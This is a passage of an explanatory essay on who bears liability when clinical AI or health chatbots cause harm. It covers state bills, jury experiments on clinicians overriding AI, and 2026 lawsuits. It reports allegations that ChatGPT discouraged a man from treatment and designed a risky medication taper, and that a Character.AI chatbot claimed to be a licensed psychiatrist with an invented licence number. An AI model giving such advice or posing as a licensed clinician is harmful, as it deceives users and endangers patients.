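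Where no such rule exists, a developer can argue that the clinician's failure to override the AI, rather than the AI's error, caused the harm. A human check could then protect the company more than the patient. California's AB 2575 would rule out that argument. Missouri's SB 1598 would put more pressure on clinicians by extending malpractice to excessive reliance on AI. Manatt Health found that by about mid-2026 no state had passed a bill on liability for harm caused by AI tools, and a presentation from the State of Utah describes supervision, liability and any standard of care for AI as unsettled.

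*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants physicians, developers and healthcare organisations each to be held responsible for their own part. Physicians have an obvious interest in sharing the liability, but it makes sense to hold people responsible for what they could have prevented. For example, a doctor can't retrain the model, and a developer can't stop a hospital from giving one doctor 400 answers a day to review.

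### When a clinician overrides a right answer

If the AI had correctly suggested scabies and the clinician had rejected it in favour of dry skin, the patient's lawyer could have shown the jury that the AI had given the clinician the right diagnosis.

Jurors seem more likely to side against a doctor who misses a problem that an AI flagged. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3 percent sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9 percent did. But when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags are false alarms, the share fell to 48.8 percent. A doctor's liability for overriding an AI may therefore depend heavily on whether the jury hears how often the AI is wrong. The participants read a short case instead of sitting through a trial, so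 the percentages are only a rough guide to real verdicts.

The result gives clinicians a reason to agree with an AI they doubt, which would make them worse at catching its errors. Utah's draft might add to that pressure, because an unsure clinician would often be legally safer agreeing with the AI. Its presumption protects a clinician who follows a wrong output, but a clinician who rejects a correct one would have to rely on the more general provision that not using AI isn't in itself a breach of the standard of care.

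Doctors may reduce their legal risk by reading the case before seeing the AI's opinion. In a second experiment, about 75 percent of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent against one who had also read it beforehand. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, whether physicians read the case before or after seeing the AI's opinion made no significant difference to their overall scores. Reading first may therefore help a doctor more in court than in diagnosis, though it takes extra time.

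### When no clinician saw the answer

If someone is injured after acting on a chatbot's answer at home, there is no clinician to sue. The person or their family has to bring a claim against the company, and several did so in 2026.

In July, a Florida man who had suffered a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, sued OpenAI. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly killed him, Tanatarova reports. He also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and failing to safeguard people who seek health advice, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports that another man alleges ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health.

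The October lawsuit over the woman with epilepsy is the closest to the invented medicine case. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to taper off her anti-seizure medicine, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If that is true, the chatbot did a task that doctors normally do, in addition to failing to send her to one.

Iowa's attorney general also sued OpenAI in October, alleging that its chatbot hurts children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight states sued the company on 14 October over harms that included dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. That response does little to address the claims of adults who say they received bad medical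 advice. OpenAI could also point to its usage policies, which since October 2025 have prohibited tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The company's written policy therefore already expects human validation, but ChatGPT can answer whether or not a professional is involved.

Courts have not yet tested the claim that a chatbot's maker can be liable for unlicensed practice. Pennsylvania is suing the company behind Character.AI on this claim, alleging that one of its chatbots presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invented licence number. Manatt Health notes that the state is seeking a court order without having to prove that any patient was injured. The claim seems easier to make against a chatbot that says it is a psychiatrist than against one that answers a question about a drug.

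A family suing over an injury must also show that the advice caused it. The company can argue that the user knew they were talking to software, left out important facts or would have stopped the medicine anyway. The transcript may help settle some of this, since it records the user's questions and the chatbot's replies. Legislators have proposed ways to make such claims easier. A Louisiana bill, which died, would have made chatbot providers strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for injuries even if they had acted reasonably. An Illinois bill would limit companies' ability to disclaim liability for harmful answers.

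### People who have no clinician to ask

Mandatory review can leave people without care if no reviewer is available. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law could prematurely deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. Tanner (2026) notes in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that patients in areas short of clinicians may struggle to see one just to renew a prescription. An unreviewed answer may be the only one these patients can get in time.

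"Safe and effective" overstates the evidence, because Therabot's good results came from a trial in which staff read its replies. But the objection is reasonable even if therapy chatbots are only moderately helpful, because a ban doesn't give anyone a therapist. A Nevadan who can't afford a therapist can still confide in a general chatbot, though the law may keep them from using one designed for therapy and tested with clinicians' involvement.

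The consumer group Public Citizen takes the opposite view in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), which supports the medical board's call to suspend the renewal pilot. The group argues that clinicians remain liable for their work while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. If nobody reviews an answer and the company isn't liable for it, the patient bears the consequences of any mistake. This is especially hard on people without a clinician, because they are less likely to have anyone who would notice the mistake early, and a lawsuit takes years even if they can find a lawyer.

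Both sides have a point, and a state can address both concerns by letting AI work without review where clinicians are scarce and making the company pay when it causes harm. Utah's draft comes close to this by allowing such systems under an agreement and treating those who control them as healthcare providers. But liability costs money, and some companies would raise prices or stay away, perhaps from the places with the fewest doctors. Senator Bill Cassidy's draft federal bill could offset part of that cost by having Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own.

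Regulators would also have to decide how accurate an AI must be before it can work unreviewed. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked at a Newsweek event whether 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis, and said nobody yet knows. The answer should probably depend on what care patients would otherwise get. An AI that is slightly worse than a doctor could still be much better than no care, but a poor substitute if a clinic used it to avoid hiring a doctor.
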